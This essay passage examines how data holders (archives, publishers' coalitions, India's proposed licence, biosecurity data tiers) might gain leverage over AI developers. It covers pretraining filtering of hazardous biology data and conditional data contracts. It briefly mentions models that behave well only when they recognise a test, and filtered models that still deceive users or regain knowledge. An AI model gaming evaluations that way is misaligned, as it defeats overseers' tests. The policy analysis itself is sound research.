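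The essay's other arguments are about who is harmed by restricting access. An archive can't charge a developer for documents that anyone can read online, so it has to close them to everyone before it can bargain. Negotiated access also favours large companies over students and small start-ups. Restrictions will keep out researchers who respect the rules while scrapers carry on. Librarians at the University of North Carolina blocked and slowed AI crawlers in several ways, but the crawlers adapted each time, for example by using home internet addresses or false identities.

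Academic publishers' contracts are evidence that such restrictions can harm research. Samberg, a librarian at the University of California, Berkeley, and Hansen, the director of the Authors Alliance, published an example in December 2024. A publisher wanted a university to agree that its scholars would not use licensed articles to train any AI tool that outsiders could use, or to train a third party's tool even on a secure computer.

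Samberg and Hansen list earlier projects that these terms would have blocked. In 2017 chemists used 12,000 papers about making metal oxides to train a model that could predict the results of different reaction conditions. The clause would have barred them from sharing it. In 2023 another team trained an existing open-source program to extract facts about metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, and put the results in a public database. The clause would have forbidden the training itself.

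American publishers can impose such terms because a contract can prohibit uses that fair use would otherwise allow. EU law prevents contracts from doing this to research organisations. The clause would have restricted university researchers far more than a frontier developer that could pay for a separate licence.

The Authors Alliance essay accepts that archives must restrict some material. Records of a violent conflict or the private letters of living people can put someone in danger, and AI may make it easier to identify people whose names an archivist has removed. An archive with the only copy of such records can keep them from a developer. But it would do so to protect the people in the records, and giving the records to a developer in exchange for a promise to test its models more carefully would not make those people safer.

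## What would change if data holders bargained together?

A frontier developer can usually do without any one newspaper, archive or vendor, because another can supply something similar, but doing without all of them would be much harder. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) therefore argues that people who produce information, such as journalists, researchers and artists, should negotiate with AI companies in large groups. Publishers have begun to form such groups, and one of them signed its first customer in November 2026. None has publicly obtained a change in how a frontier developer builds or tests its models.

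### Why information sells for so little

When many sellers compete to sell the same thing, its price falls towards the cost of producing one more unit. Another copy of an article costs almost nothing, so the article's price falls towards zero however expensive the reporting was. To earn anything, a seller has to stop others from copying. Vincent and colleagues describe how societies have dealt with this problem through copyright and patents, secrecy, monopolies and public money, such as American spending on basic research during the Cold War.

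Vincent and colleagues argue that AI removes a protection that information producers used to have by default. A published study was of little use to someone who couldn't understand it, so people with the right training could earn a living by interpreting it. A model can now extract findings from thousands of studies, and copyright doesn't cover findings. Most of the profits will then go to whoever has the most capital to act on those findings. They call the extreme outcome a "capital singularity", in which wealth, information and market power end up with very few companies, or only one.

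One proposed remedy is the trusted data intermediary, an organisation that licenses data on behalf of many producers. It would negotiate the price, the permitted uses and the reports a developer must provide. Intermediaries could grow out of existing professions such as medicine, journalism and academia. They would also have to close off other ways to get the data, since a developer won't pay for text it can get elsewhere.

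*Sectoral Data Bargaining*, by Prewitt's organisation RadicalxChange, describes two small pilots the organisation has started. RadicalxChange worked with the Serpentine gallery's technology team and the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst to write rules for managing a collection of British choir recordings for AI training. It is also building a tool with OpenMined that would let news organisations control who may train on their archives. RadicalxChange wants everyone to have the right to leave an intermediary, a right that protects members but makes it harder for the intermediary to promise a developer a complete collection.

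### The safety argument

Vincent and colleagues want AI safety advocates to fund and campaign for collective bargaining. They expect that a company that came to dominate the economy would have set safety aside to get there, because more careful rivals would have fallen behind. If data producers kept a larger share of the profits, winning such a race would be less profitable. This effect is plausible but indirect. Investors and national rivalry also drive the race, and data fees would have to be large to change who wins it.

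They also expect regular negotiations to make developers more accountable. A developer that chose its data with the producers would know more about what went into its models and could better predict harm. This depends on the developer still needing the producers after the first delivery.

Data holders' most practical safety argument is that outsiders can test a powerful model only if they have information its developer lacks, because a test reveals little if the model has already seen the answers. If a group of hospitals held 5,000 unpublished cases with known outcomes, for example, a regulator could ask a model to diagnose the patients and compare its answers with those outcomes.

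This argument is stronger than the other two because it doesn't require the hospitals to outbargain anyone. They only have to keep the cases private and let an evaluator use them. Bargaining as a group would mainly stop one hospital from selling cases that the others were saving for tests. Tests on private cases are better at measuring competence than at detecting a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

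Vincent and colleagues prefer bargaining to relying on regulation, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. But their plan also needs governments to act, since competition law may forbid the bargaining.

### What publishers have built

British media companies including the BBC, the Financial Times and The Guardian founded the largest news coalition, SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights). The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist joined in October 2026, when SPUR had more than 80 members in over 20 countries (The Straits Times, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*, 2026). In November, the owner of the Daily Mail joined the board of SPUR, which is nicknamed the "NATO of news" (Owen, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, 2026). Unlike NATO,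 SPUR has no promise of mutual defence. It doesn't sell licences, and the Reuters Institute notes that its members are free to make their own deals.

SPUR works on technical standards instead. Its Content Telemetry Standard asks AI companies to record when they retrieve news, cite it or use it as evidence (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). Without such records, a publisher paid by use would have to trust the developer's own count. SPUR has invited technology companies to join its advisory board. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, relays one reason such companies might not bother with licences. Services such as Exa and Parallel offer free credits for fetching web content, so a company can get an article much faster than it can negotiate for it.

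Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, lets websites add licensing terms that crawlers can read to their robots.txt files. The options include free use, attribution, a subscription, a fee per crawl and a fee each time the content helps produce an answer, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*. Websites can also join a collective that sells AI companies one blanket licence to everything its members offer. The collective is modelled on ASCAP and BMI, the American societies that license songs to radio stations and bars and pass the royalties to songwriters.

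The collective had just over 50 partners in its first months. By 2026 it had about 1,500 media members, including The Guardian, the Associated Press and Reddit. In November 2026 it took the name Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) and announced a group of more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Partners and brands are different units, so comparing these numbers exaggerates the growth.

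Yahoo was the first company to buy a licence from the RSL collective, for an AI search tool called Scout. It pays an undisclosed fee linked to revenue. Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content* lists Yahoo among the collective's original members, so it was already a supporter, and it isn't a frontier developer. A better test will be whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signs. RSL can't make them sign by itself, since an American judge has ruled that robots.txt is only a request. *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*, a briefing from the law firm Crowell, treats the enforceability of RSL's terms as an open question.

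### India's compulsory licence

A government can also require collective payment. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from a committee appointed by India's commerce ministry, proposes letting developers train on any copyrighted work they have lawfully accessed in return for a percentage of the revenue from the resulting systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which courts could review. A non-profit run by rights holders' societies would collect the money, and creators who belonged to no society could still claim a share if they registered their works.

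The committee rejected an opt-out like the European Union's. It argued that small creators often don't know how to opt out and can't tell whether a developer has obeyed, while large companies can negotiate by threatening to opt out. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted a free exception for training. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, formally dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out. Every representative of the content industry wanted voluntary licences.

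The proposal would guarantee creators some income but take away their leverage, because they could no longer withhold published work. A newspaper couldn't ask for a safety test in return for its archive if the developer already had a right to use it. Holders of unpublished material could apparently still refuse, since the licence covers only works the developer has lawfully accessed. The government could attach safety conditions to the licence, but the committee's stated aims are mostly about access, cost and fair payment.

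The plan has stalled. The committee's second paper was due in February 2026 but was still not ready in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI, as Thyagarajan explains in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The judge found provisionally that OpenAI's training was fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. If that finding stands, developers will have little reason to accept a levy on training they can already do for free.

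### Why coalitions struggle to hold out

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing on a price or jointly refusing a buyer. Vincent and colleagues suspect that this is the most basic obstacle to collective bargaining, because data producers might not organise if they fear prosecution. They want the American competition authorities to declare such bargaining groups lawful, and add that individual states might be able to help. In a 1943 case about California raisin growers, the US Supreme Court held that federal competition law doesn't forbid restrictions that a state itself imposes. A state could perhaps rely on that ruling to set up and supervise a bargaining body.

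The music societies operate lawfully, but on terms that would weaken a data coalition. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat their blanket licences as automatically illegal, partly because songwriters could still sell licences on their own. Under a settlement with the US government, ASCAP must license anyone who asks, and a federal judge sets the fee if they can't agree on one. A data collective under the same rules could raise its members' income, but it couldn't refuse to license a reckless developer.

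Members also have a strong incentive to sign alone. Suppose a country has ten newspapers, and a developer values access to any one of them at $10 million a year and each additional one at $1 million. Access to all ten is then worth $19 million. If the coalition asks for $15 million, or $1.5 million each, the developer gains $4 million by accepting. But the developer gains $6 million by paying one newspaper $4 million to sign alone, and that newspaper earns more than twice its share of the joint deal. The other nine can then ask for at most $1 million each.

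Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who used to work for Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. SPUR and the ILC can't prevent this because both let members negotiate separately. At least three of the eight organisations on SPUR's board (the Financial Times, The Guardian and AP) already have deals with OpenAI.

Danish publishers have stayed together in a collective management organisation, formed in 2021, that represents almost the whole national news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines covering snippets in search results, though it still disagrees with Google about the final price. Neither it nor any Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI. Many of the technology companies it approached declined mediation or arbitration,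 so it sued OpenAI and LinkedIn in February 2026.

The Danish case suggests that bargaining together may not be enough. OpenAI may not want to set a precedent by paying a whole industry, or it may not think news from a country of six million people is worth the price the publishers want. It can also answer many questions about Denmark from foreign coverage and openly licensed text.

Bargaining with developers abroad is also difficult. The ILC hopes to make reciprocal agreements with national organisations like Denmark's, so that each can sell licences on behalf of the other's members. This would bring in more sellers but wouldn't force a developer in another country to buy. A government could, however, charge foreign developers on their sales in its territory, wherever they trained their models.

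Rights holders have overcome all of these obstacles at least once. *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) points out that Hollywood studios controlled the licence for the copy protection on DVDs. Manufacturers had to sign it for their machines to play the studios' films, so the studios, though competitors, together dictated how DVD players worked. But a DVD player is nearly useless without films, whereas a chatbot can still answer most questions without one group's articles.

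### Data strikes and rare expertise

People who have no contract to negotiate can still act together by withholding their data (a data strike) or giving it to a rival developer they prefer (conscious data contribution). Vincent's *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026) says that larger training sets have made both tactics harder. As a rough illustration, one person's data in a dataset of ten people might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, while one person's data among ten million might add 0.001 points.

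The guide appeared during QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI that followed a dispute over AI companies' dealings with the US government. Its organisers claimed 1.5 million participants. OpenAI lost customers as well as data, so if the boycott had an effect, we couldn't tell whether the missing data contributed to it. Vincent recommends easy preparations, such as turning off the setting that lets a company train on one's chats, exporting old conversations and regularly switching between products.

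Vincent now sees more leverage in scarce data, especially data for evaluating models. As developers sell general-purpose models in more fields, they depend on more small groups of experts with unusual knowledge who can judge whether an answer is right. A small group, such as ten specialists in a rare disease, can agree on terms much more easily than millions of forum users can.

Small groups are easier to organise, but they usually threaten only a small part of a developer's business. If the ten specialists refused to help, OpenAI might delay a product for that disease without changing anything else. In larger fields such as accounting, a vendor like Mercor can find other experts. The most promising groups are in fields that matter commercially but have few qualified people, or in fields where a professional body can speak for most practitioners.

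Withholding evaluation data also harms safety, because nobody finds the flaws that the tests would have revealed. Experts could do better by running the tests themselves, keeping the questions secret and refusing to endorse a model that failed. This would give them leverage if hospitals or insurers insisted on an endorsement before buying.

### Would expensive data slow AI development?

Some contributors to effective-altruist forums want data to be expensive because they hope it would slow AI development and give safety researchers more time. They compare data to oil. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, gained its power over the West in 1973, when an embargo by Arab producers quadrupled the price of oil within months. These contributors think a data cartel backed by strong data protection laws could gain similar power over AI companies.

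Supporters of collective bargaining mostly expect the opposite. Vincent and colleagues argue that it would improve AI by keeping up the supply of good new information, and RadicalxChange predicts progress that is "both faster and more responsible". At least one group must be wrong, and current prices are far too low for us to tell which. OpenAI's five publisher deals with reported annual prices cost about $80 million a year in total. It is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, more than 200 times as much. Even if all 24 of the OpenAI deals that were public in June cost as much as News Corp's, the total would be $1.2 billion a year, or about 6% of the computing budget.

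A successful cartel could charge much more. Mather Economics, which analyses data for publishers, estimates that collective licensing could bring them 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, Sara Guaglione reports in Digiday. Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion, spends $19 billion on computing and doubles that budget every year. A 15% fee would cost $3 billion. If the developer took all of it from computing, it would reach its planned level of spending about three months late. A 35% fee would delay it by about eight months. In both cases the delay would stay the same length in later years, because the smaller budget would still double every year. A developer that could raise prices or find new investors would lose less time.

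Refusing to sell at any price could harm developers more, since all the openly licensed text that researchers have gathered would cover only a fraction of a frontier training run. But developers would keep the text they have already copied, unlike a refinery, which uses up its oil and needs more the next day. An embargo would therefore mostly stop the supply of new material, and developers could still improve their models through post-training.

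A cartel that wanted to slow frontier models would do better to withhold expert-made training tasks, because developers need new ones for each model. The vendors that sell those tasks have little reason to join, since they get most of their income from the same developers and an embargo would probably ruin the vendors first.

### Who would pay most?

A fixed price per work would hurt small developers far more than large ones. Licensing all of Books3 at HarperCollins's price would cost about $980 million, which is 5% of OpenAI's projected computing budget but more than almost any university could pay. The largest developers also copied much of the web before publishers began to block them. A start-up founded next year would have to buy what they got for free, so expensive data could strengthen the companies that Vincent and colleagues want to restrain.

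Linking the fee to revenue reduces this problem. Doug Leeds, co-founder of the ILC, told Guaglione that the percentage its licensees pay rises with their revenue, which leaves room for new companies. A university that earned nothing from its model would presumably owe little. Developers that give their models away are harder to charge this way, because they may earn nothing while other companies profit from running the models. The collective would have to charge those companies, which could be anywhere in the world, or refuse to license open models.

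Vincent and colleagues suggest another approach, in which intermediaries would share data under an open licence that excludes only market leaders, so the burden would fall on the companies with the most power. For this to work, the intermediaries would have to stop a market leader from obtaining the data through a smaller partner or by training on that partner's model.

In India, the Delhi judge and the government's committee both worried about small developers but reached different conclusions. The judge thought that needing licences from many sources would make building a language model uneconomic, especially for Indian companies. The committee agreed that long negotiations hold back start-ups, so it proposed a single payment. Whether start-ups could afford it depends on the rate, which the committee left open. A company with $10 million in revenue and $1 million in profit would lose half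 its profit to a 5% levy on revenue.

People who don't build AI can also lose access when publishers restrict their sites. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit what the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, can collect from them, according to the technology blog Techdirt. Large publishers such as The New York Times had already started blocking it because they feared AI companies would scrape its copies. OpenAI can still buy a licence to those articles, but a historian who needs an article after the newspaper has shut down may find no public copy.

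## Does withholding dangerous data make models safer?

Publishers that close their archives to AI companies mostly want money, but some biologists and lawyers want to restrict a much smaller body of data because a model trained on it might help someone design a virus that could cause a pandemic. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data about disease-causing organisms into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with tighter access at each level. Bloomfield and several co-authors also argued for such controls in *Science* in February 2026. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA.

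The proposal is mainly about specialised biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Evo 2, for example, predicts the next letter in a stretch of DNA, and ESM3 designs new proteins. Jassi Pannu, a Johns Hopkins researcher and co-author of the proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude are not the concern.

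Academics usually publish the weights of biology models so that others can use and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. Pannu says in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Bioinfohazards* that restricting the models looked intractable because the field is built on sharing them, so the group turned to restricting the data. The distinction between biology models and frontier models may not last. Pannu expects laboratories to connect general-purpose AI agents to biology models and to robots that run the experiments, and to improve the models with each round of results.

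### The five levels

| Level | Kind of data | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | Basic genetic and structural data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on how animal viruses behave and move between species | Researchers with a verified identity | Also physical security keys and hidden markers for tracing leaks |
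| BDL-3 | Data linking human viruses to traits such as how easily they spread | Researchers with approval for a particular use | Also a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Researchers who pass screening in advance | The same, with stricter identity checks |

The names resemble those of the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling live organisms, but the scales are separate. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it.

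At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to the data in a trusted research environment, and only results that pass a check could leave. Ukraine shares its battlefield footage in a similar way. Britain's OpenSAFELY platform has done the same with health records since 2020 and covers 95% of the population, according to Pannu. For a model trained on the most hazardous data, the environment should block the export of its weights. It could also require safety tests before any model leaves and make the developer accept limits on its release, a conduct condition that would apply only to that model.

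Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind companies as well as universities and apply only to new data.

### Why its supporters think data is the right place to intervene

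The restrictions would cover only a small share of biological data. Pannu guesses that about 99% would stay open, though nobody keeps a full count. MaveDB, a public repository of experiments on how mutations change what genes and proteins do, holds 45 datasets on viruses, about 2% of its total.

The most sensitive data is expensive to produce. Scientists can read a virus's genetic sequence cheaply, but finding out what each change does requires laboratory work and rare expertise. Computing power and code are much easier to get, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues consider data one of the most promising points for control. Pannu estimates that the upper levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. The number could be higher, because work in private companies is harder to see. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) write in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* that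 most of the high-level data comes from the United States, so American rules alone would cover much of it.

Most of this data does not exist yet. Even for well-known viruses, researchers have measured the effects of only some possible mutations. Pannu expects funding from the US government's Genesis Mission, the OpenAI Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub to change this, and wants the rules in place first.

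In principle, this data meets the conditions for leverage better than almost anything a publisher owns. Few laboratories make it, they can refuse to share it, and new experiments keep adding to it. But withholding data for safety requires more cooperation than withholding it to bargain. A newspaper can bargain with OpenAI by withholding its own articles, even if other newspapers sell theirs. To keep a dangerous capability out of every model, all the laboratories have to refuse everyone who might misuse their data, because a single open copy could defeat the effort. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system would work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopted similar rules. Pannu is hopeful because a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state, which would struggle to protect its own people from it.

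### What models lose when developers leave data out

Some developers of biology models have already tried excluding data. Evo 2's developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, but left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, and ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on certain tasks involving the excluded kinds of virus. EvolutionaryScale removed viral proteins from the training data of the open version of ESM3, which also became noticeably worse on virus-related tests.

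Pannu worked on the Evo 2 exclusion, so is not a neutral judge of it, but the team published its test results. These results matter because a model that had learned general biology well might have used data on related organisms to make up for the excluded data, but Evo 2 did not, at least at this scale.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program flagged every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the main collection. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of pretraining and put back almost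 half of them as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The team then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless biology, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions could be guessed without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. On the questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, the filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one. On a harder version, in which a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not lower scores on unrelated subjects.

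General ability also hardly changed in Fan and colleagues' experiment with opt-outs. The redundancy in training data that weakens a publisher's bargaining position also lets a developer filter out documents with little loss of general ability. Specialised knowledge comes from relatively few documents, so removing them largely removes it.

*Deep Ignorance* has several limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Their models were weaker than other open models of the same size and were not trained as chatbots. The questions measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm. The filters also removed a lot of harmless text, which could have effects that standard tests miss. The filtered models resisted tampering more than ten times better than models protected only by post-training, but later training can restore some of the missing knowledge.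 *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes filtering as effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents to remove that would prevent this. If they are right, withholding data would do little to stop a model from deceiving its users.

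Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model. A frontier training run uses at least 30 times as much text as these models did, and a model that reasons well might work out some of what it never read. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but that none had explained exactly what it removed or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection the filtering gives.

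### Voluntary exclusion depends on each team's judgement

Developers decide for themselves whether to leave out viral data. Pannu told Axios in February 2026 that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some frontier developers were making their "best guess".

Other teams have guessed differently. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model for studying viruses that was trained on viral data, and judges the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its collection infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models trained on data that includes human pathogens, and argues that they are much less risky than Evo because they analyse sequences and do not generate new ones. Both arguments may be sound, but neither team had to convince anyone else before release.

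Access rules would take away developers' choice of whether to train on dangerous new data. A careful developer would lose little, because it would have left the material out anyway. The rules would mainly restrain a developer that saw no problem with using it, or someone who wanted to modify an open model for harmful purposes.

### Would the rules slow the response to an outbreak?

A University of Virginia academic's blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), examines a scenario in which the framework was in force in January 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and such data might belong in BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech used early data to choose their vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization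 (WHO) declared a pandemic in March.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The post supports the framework but argues that this exception would probably come too late. A panel of experts would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the virus was, and perhaps before the panel had met.

An automatic exception would avoid that delay. For example, the rules could leave data on any newly discovered human virus open for six months unless the panel objected. But some dangerous data would stay public, since no one can take it back after the outbreak.

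Much of the preparation for COVID-19 vaccines also happened years before the outbreak. Pannu points out that researchers knew which part of the virus to target because of earlier work on its relative, the first SARS virus. An exception that begins with an outbreak would not help that kind of research. Vaccine scientists could still get access under the framework, but they would need permission first. Pannu adds that designing the vaccine took little time compared with clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution, so waiting a few days for approval would probably have added little to the total. A wait of several months would have been much more serious.

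### Other objections

A lot of relevant data is already public. GenBank, an American government archive, holds more than 40 petabytes of genetic sequences, and the genomes of some very dangerous viruses have been online for years. Pannu agrees that removing them would be hopeless. The case for withholding data is therefore weakest at BDL-1, where new sequences would join a huge open collection of similar ones, and stronger at the upper levels, where little data exists so far.

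It is also uncertain whether the upper levels cover the right data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need laboratory measurements of what viruses do. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and say they would have to revise the levels if this approach worked broadly. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review article, cites experts who doubt that excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The Evo 2 and ESM3 results are evidence against that view, but they cover only two models. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses and ask for more experiments that add or remove one type of data at a time.

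Scientists also worry that restricting data would burden research. The WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that restricting large swaths of biological data would be impractical and hinder research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which already controls access to human genetic data to protect privacy, can take months to answer a request, and its refusals are hard to challenge. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) adds that universities promote scientists for open publications and software, and that most promotion committees would give little credit for controlled-access releases.

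Bloomfield and colleagues answer some of these complaints with the guaranteed deadlines, the right of appeal and public money for a shared secure platform. They also argue that if the data needed to misuse a biology model is hard to get, its developers have less reason to keep the model closed. Whether researchers would accept the trade depends mostly on how narrow the levels stay, and a board that would be blamed for any disaster might be tempted to widen them.

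A model can also use knowledge it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. This matters more now that AI agents routinely search the web, where a filtered model can look up whatever is public.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model adds less than it seems to. This is less convincing for a capable agent, which can find, read and combine sources that a novice would not understand. Their other suggestion, which is more useful for closed models, is that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights, store it in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

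Filtering and retrieval controls both fail if the material is freely available online. Limits on releasing new data would also help, because a search tool can't find results that a laboratory has never posted.

### Who has adopted such limits?

By early December 2026, no government, research funder or journal appears to have adopted the levels or a comparable limit on pathogen data for AI training. Most activity has consisted of proposals. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes a managed-access system for American biological data in general, and is as concerned with connecting scattered datasets as with security. In August, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, made recommendations on biological data governance and listed proposed legislation on AI and biosecurity. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House,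 argued in October that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis (Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*).

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for using AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats.

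Journals faced a similar question in 2011, when two teams submitted papers showing how to make a dangerous bird flu virus spread between mammals. The journals alerted the US government, whose advisers recommended withholding the key details, but the journals published the results in 2012. The data already existed by the time the editors had to decide. The BDL framework is meant to avoid this problem by classifying data before scientists collect it.

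Research grants may be the quickest way to get the rules adopted. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write a first version if Congress does not act, much as it did with safety rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Such rules would bind only institutions that take NIH money, so they might miss some of the largest new datasets. Pannu expects the OpenAI Foundation to spend billions of dollars on producing data, which would make a frontier developer's own foundation a data holder. The rules would not necessarily cover the foundation's data or its decision to share it.

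## Could data be supplied on condition that a developer behaves safely?

Controls on virus data would require a government or research funder to make rules. A publisher or hospital could instead supply data under a contract that requires the developer to behave safely, for example by letting outsiders test each model before release. No publicly known deal contains such a requirement. Several researchers have suggested the idea, but mostly without saying what the contract would require. A single data holder could probably obtain promises that are inexpensive for the developer to keep and easy to check, but it would have to accept less money for its data.

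### Proposals to trade data for influence

Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, propose that people who supply data to improve a model receive an ownership stake or some say in how the company runs the model. Users could rate a model's answers in return for a stake, and specialists could contribute examples for post-training. Organisations with private records, such as hospitals and banks, could act as fiduciaries and let models learn from the records using methods that protect privacy. A fiduciary must put the interests of the people in the records first. Huang and Siddarth leave the details, including which decisions contributors would have a say in, to further research.

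Ownership alone would give most contributors very little influence. A publisher that took a $50 million fee as shares in a developer worth $500 billion would own 0.01% of the company. It would also profit when the developer sold more, which could make it less eager to ask for caution. A seat on the committee that approves releases would give it much more influence, but a developer is unlikely to offer one in exchange for a news archive.

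Vincent's *Flywheels and Bargaining Power* is about public projects that collect data from AI users. Contributors could attach terms to each item, and one example, in a parenthesis, is "you must follow this policy around openness, safety, alignment, etc". Vincent doesn't explain what the policy would require or who would check it.

Contributors could put pressure on a developer by no longer labelling good and bad answers, limiting how much data they release each month, or allowing new data to be used only for testing models. They could also forbid training on their data until the developer met a condition on funding, governance or attribution. But they can't take back anything they have already released under an irrevocable open licence.

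Hausenloy and colleagues offer the most detailed proposals, but they intend them as government rules rather than contract terms. They work out five and only sketch ten more. The five are:

- Producers of dangerous data would plant canary tokens, unique marker strings that can reveal whether a model trained on the data.
- Developers would have to filter harmful material out of their training data.
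- Above a certain threshold, developers and data vendors would have to disclose their datasets to an outside evaluator.
- Developers and vendors would have to protect their datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, from theft.
- Vendors would have to verify the identity of customers who ask for certain datasets and report them to the government.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes similar customer checks, under which the US government could make cloud companies report high-risk customers and refuse to serve some of them. Such checks control who gets the data but not what the buyer does with it. A data holder could turn the rules on filtering, disclosure and security into conduct conditions by asking buyers to promise to follow them. However, a regulator can impose these rules on every developer, while a data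 holder has to use its bargaining power to get each buyer to agree.

### What a condition costs the holder

A deal is possible only if the price plus the developer's cost of meeting the condition is no more than the extra value the developer would get from the data compared with its best alternative.

In an example with invented numbers, a medical publisher's journals have an added value of $20 million a year. Preparing and supplying them costs the publisher $2 million, so it won't accept less. Without a condition, any price from $2 million to $20 million would suit both sides, and we assume they settle in the middle, at $11 million. The developer is about to release a model that will earn it $2 million a day, and it can't make up income lost to a delay.

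| Condition | Cost to developer ($ million) | Most the developer would pay ($ million) | Price if they settle in the middle ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| Publish safety test results | 1 | 19 | 10.5 |
| Let outsiders test the model | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Delay the release by 7 days | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Delay the release by 30 days | 60 | nothing | no deal |

Requiring the developer to publish test results lowers the publisher's price by $0.5 million. The developer bears the other $0.5 million of the cost because the two sides split the gains evenly. A publisher with enough bargaining power to charge the full $20 million would bear the whole $1 million cost, since its price would fall to $19 million.

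A week's delay would cost the publisher $7 million, almost two thirds of its income from the deal. A month's delay would cost the developer three times the value the data adds, so no deal would be possible. The publisher could obtain a delay of at most nine days, and the price it received would then only cover its costs.

Conditions that are easy to meet have a different weakness, because the developer may have planned to meet them anyway. If it already publishes test results, promising to publish them changes nothing at first. The promise could still matter later, because the developer would have to keep publishing until the contract ended, even if its rivals stopped.

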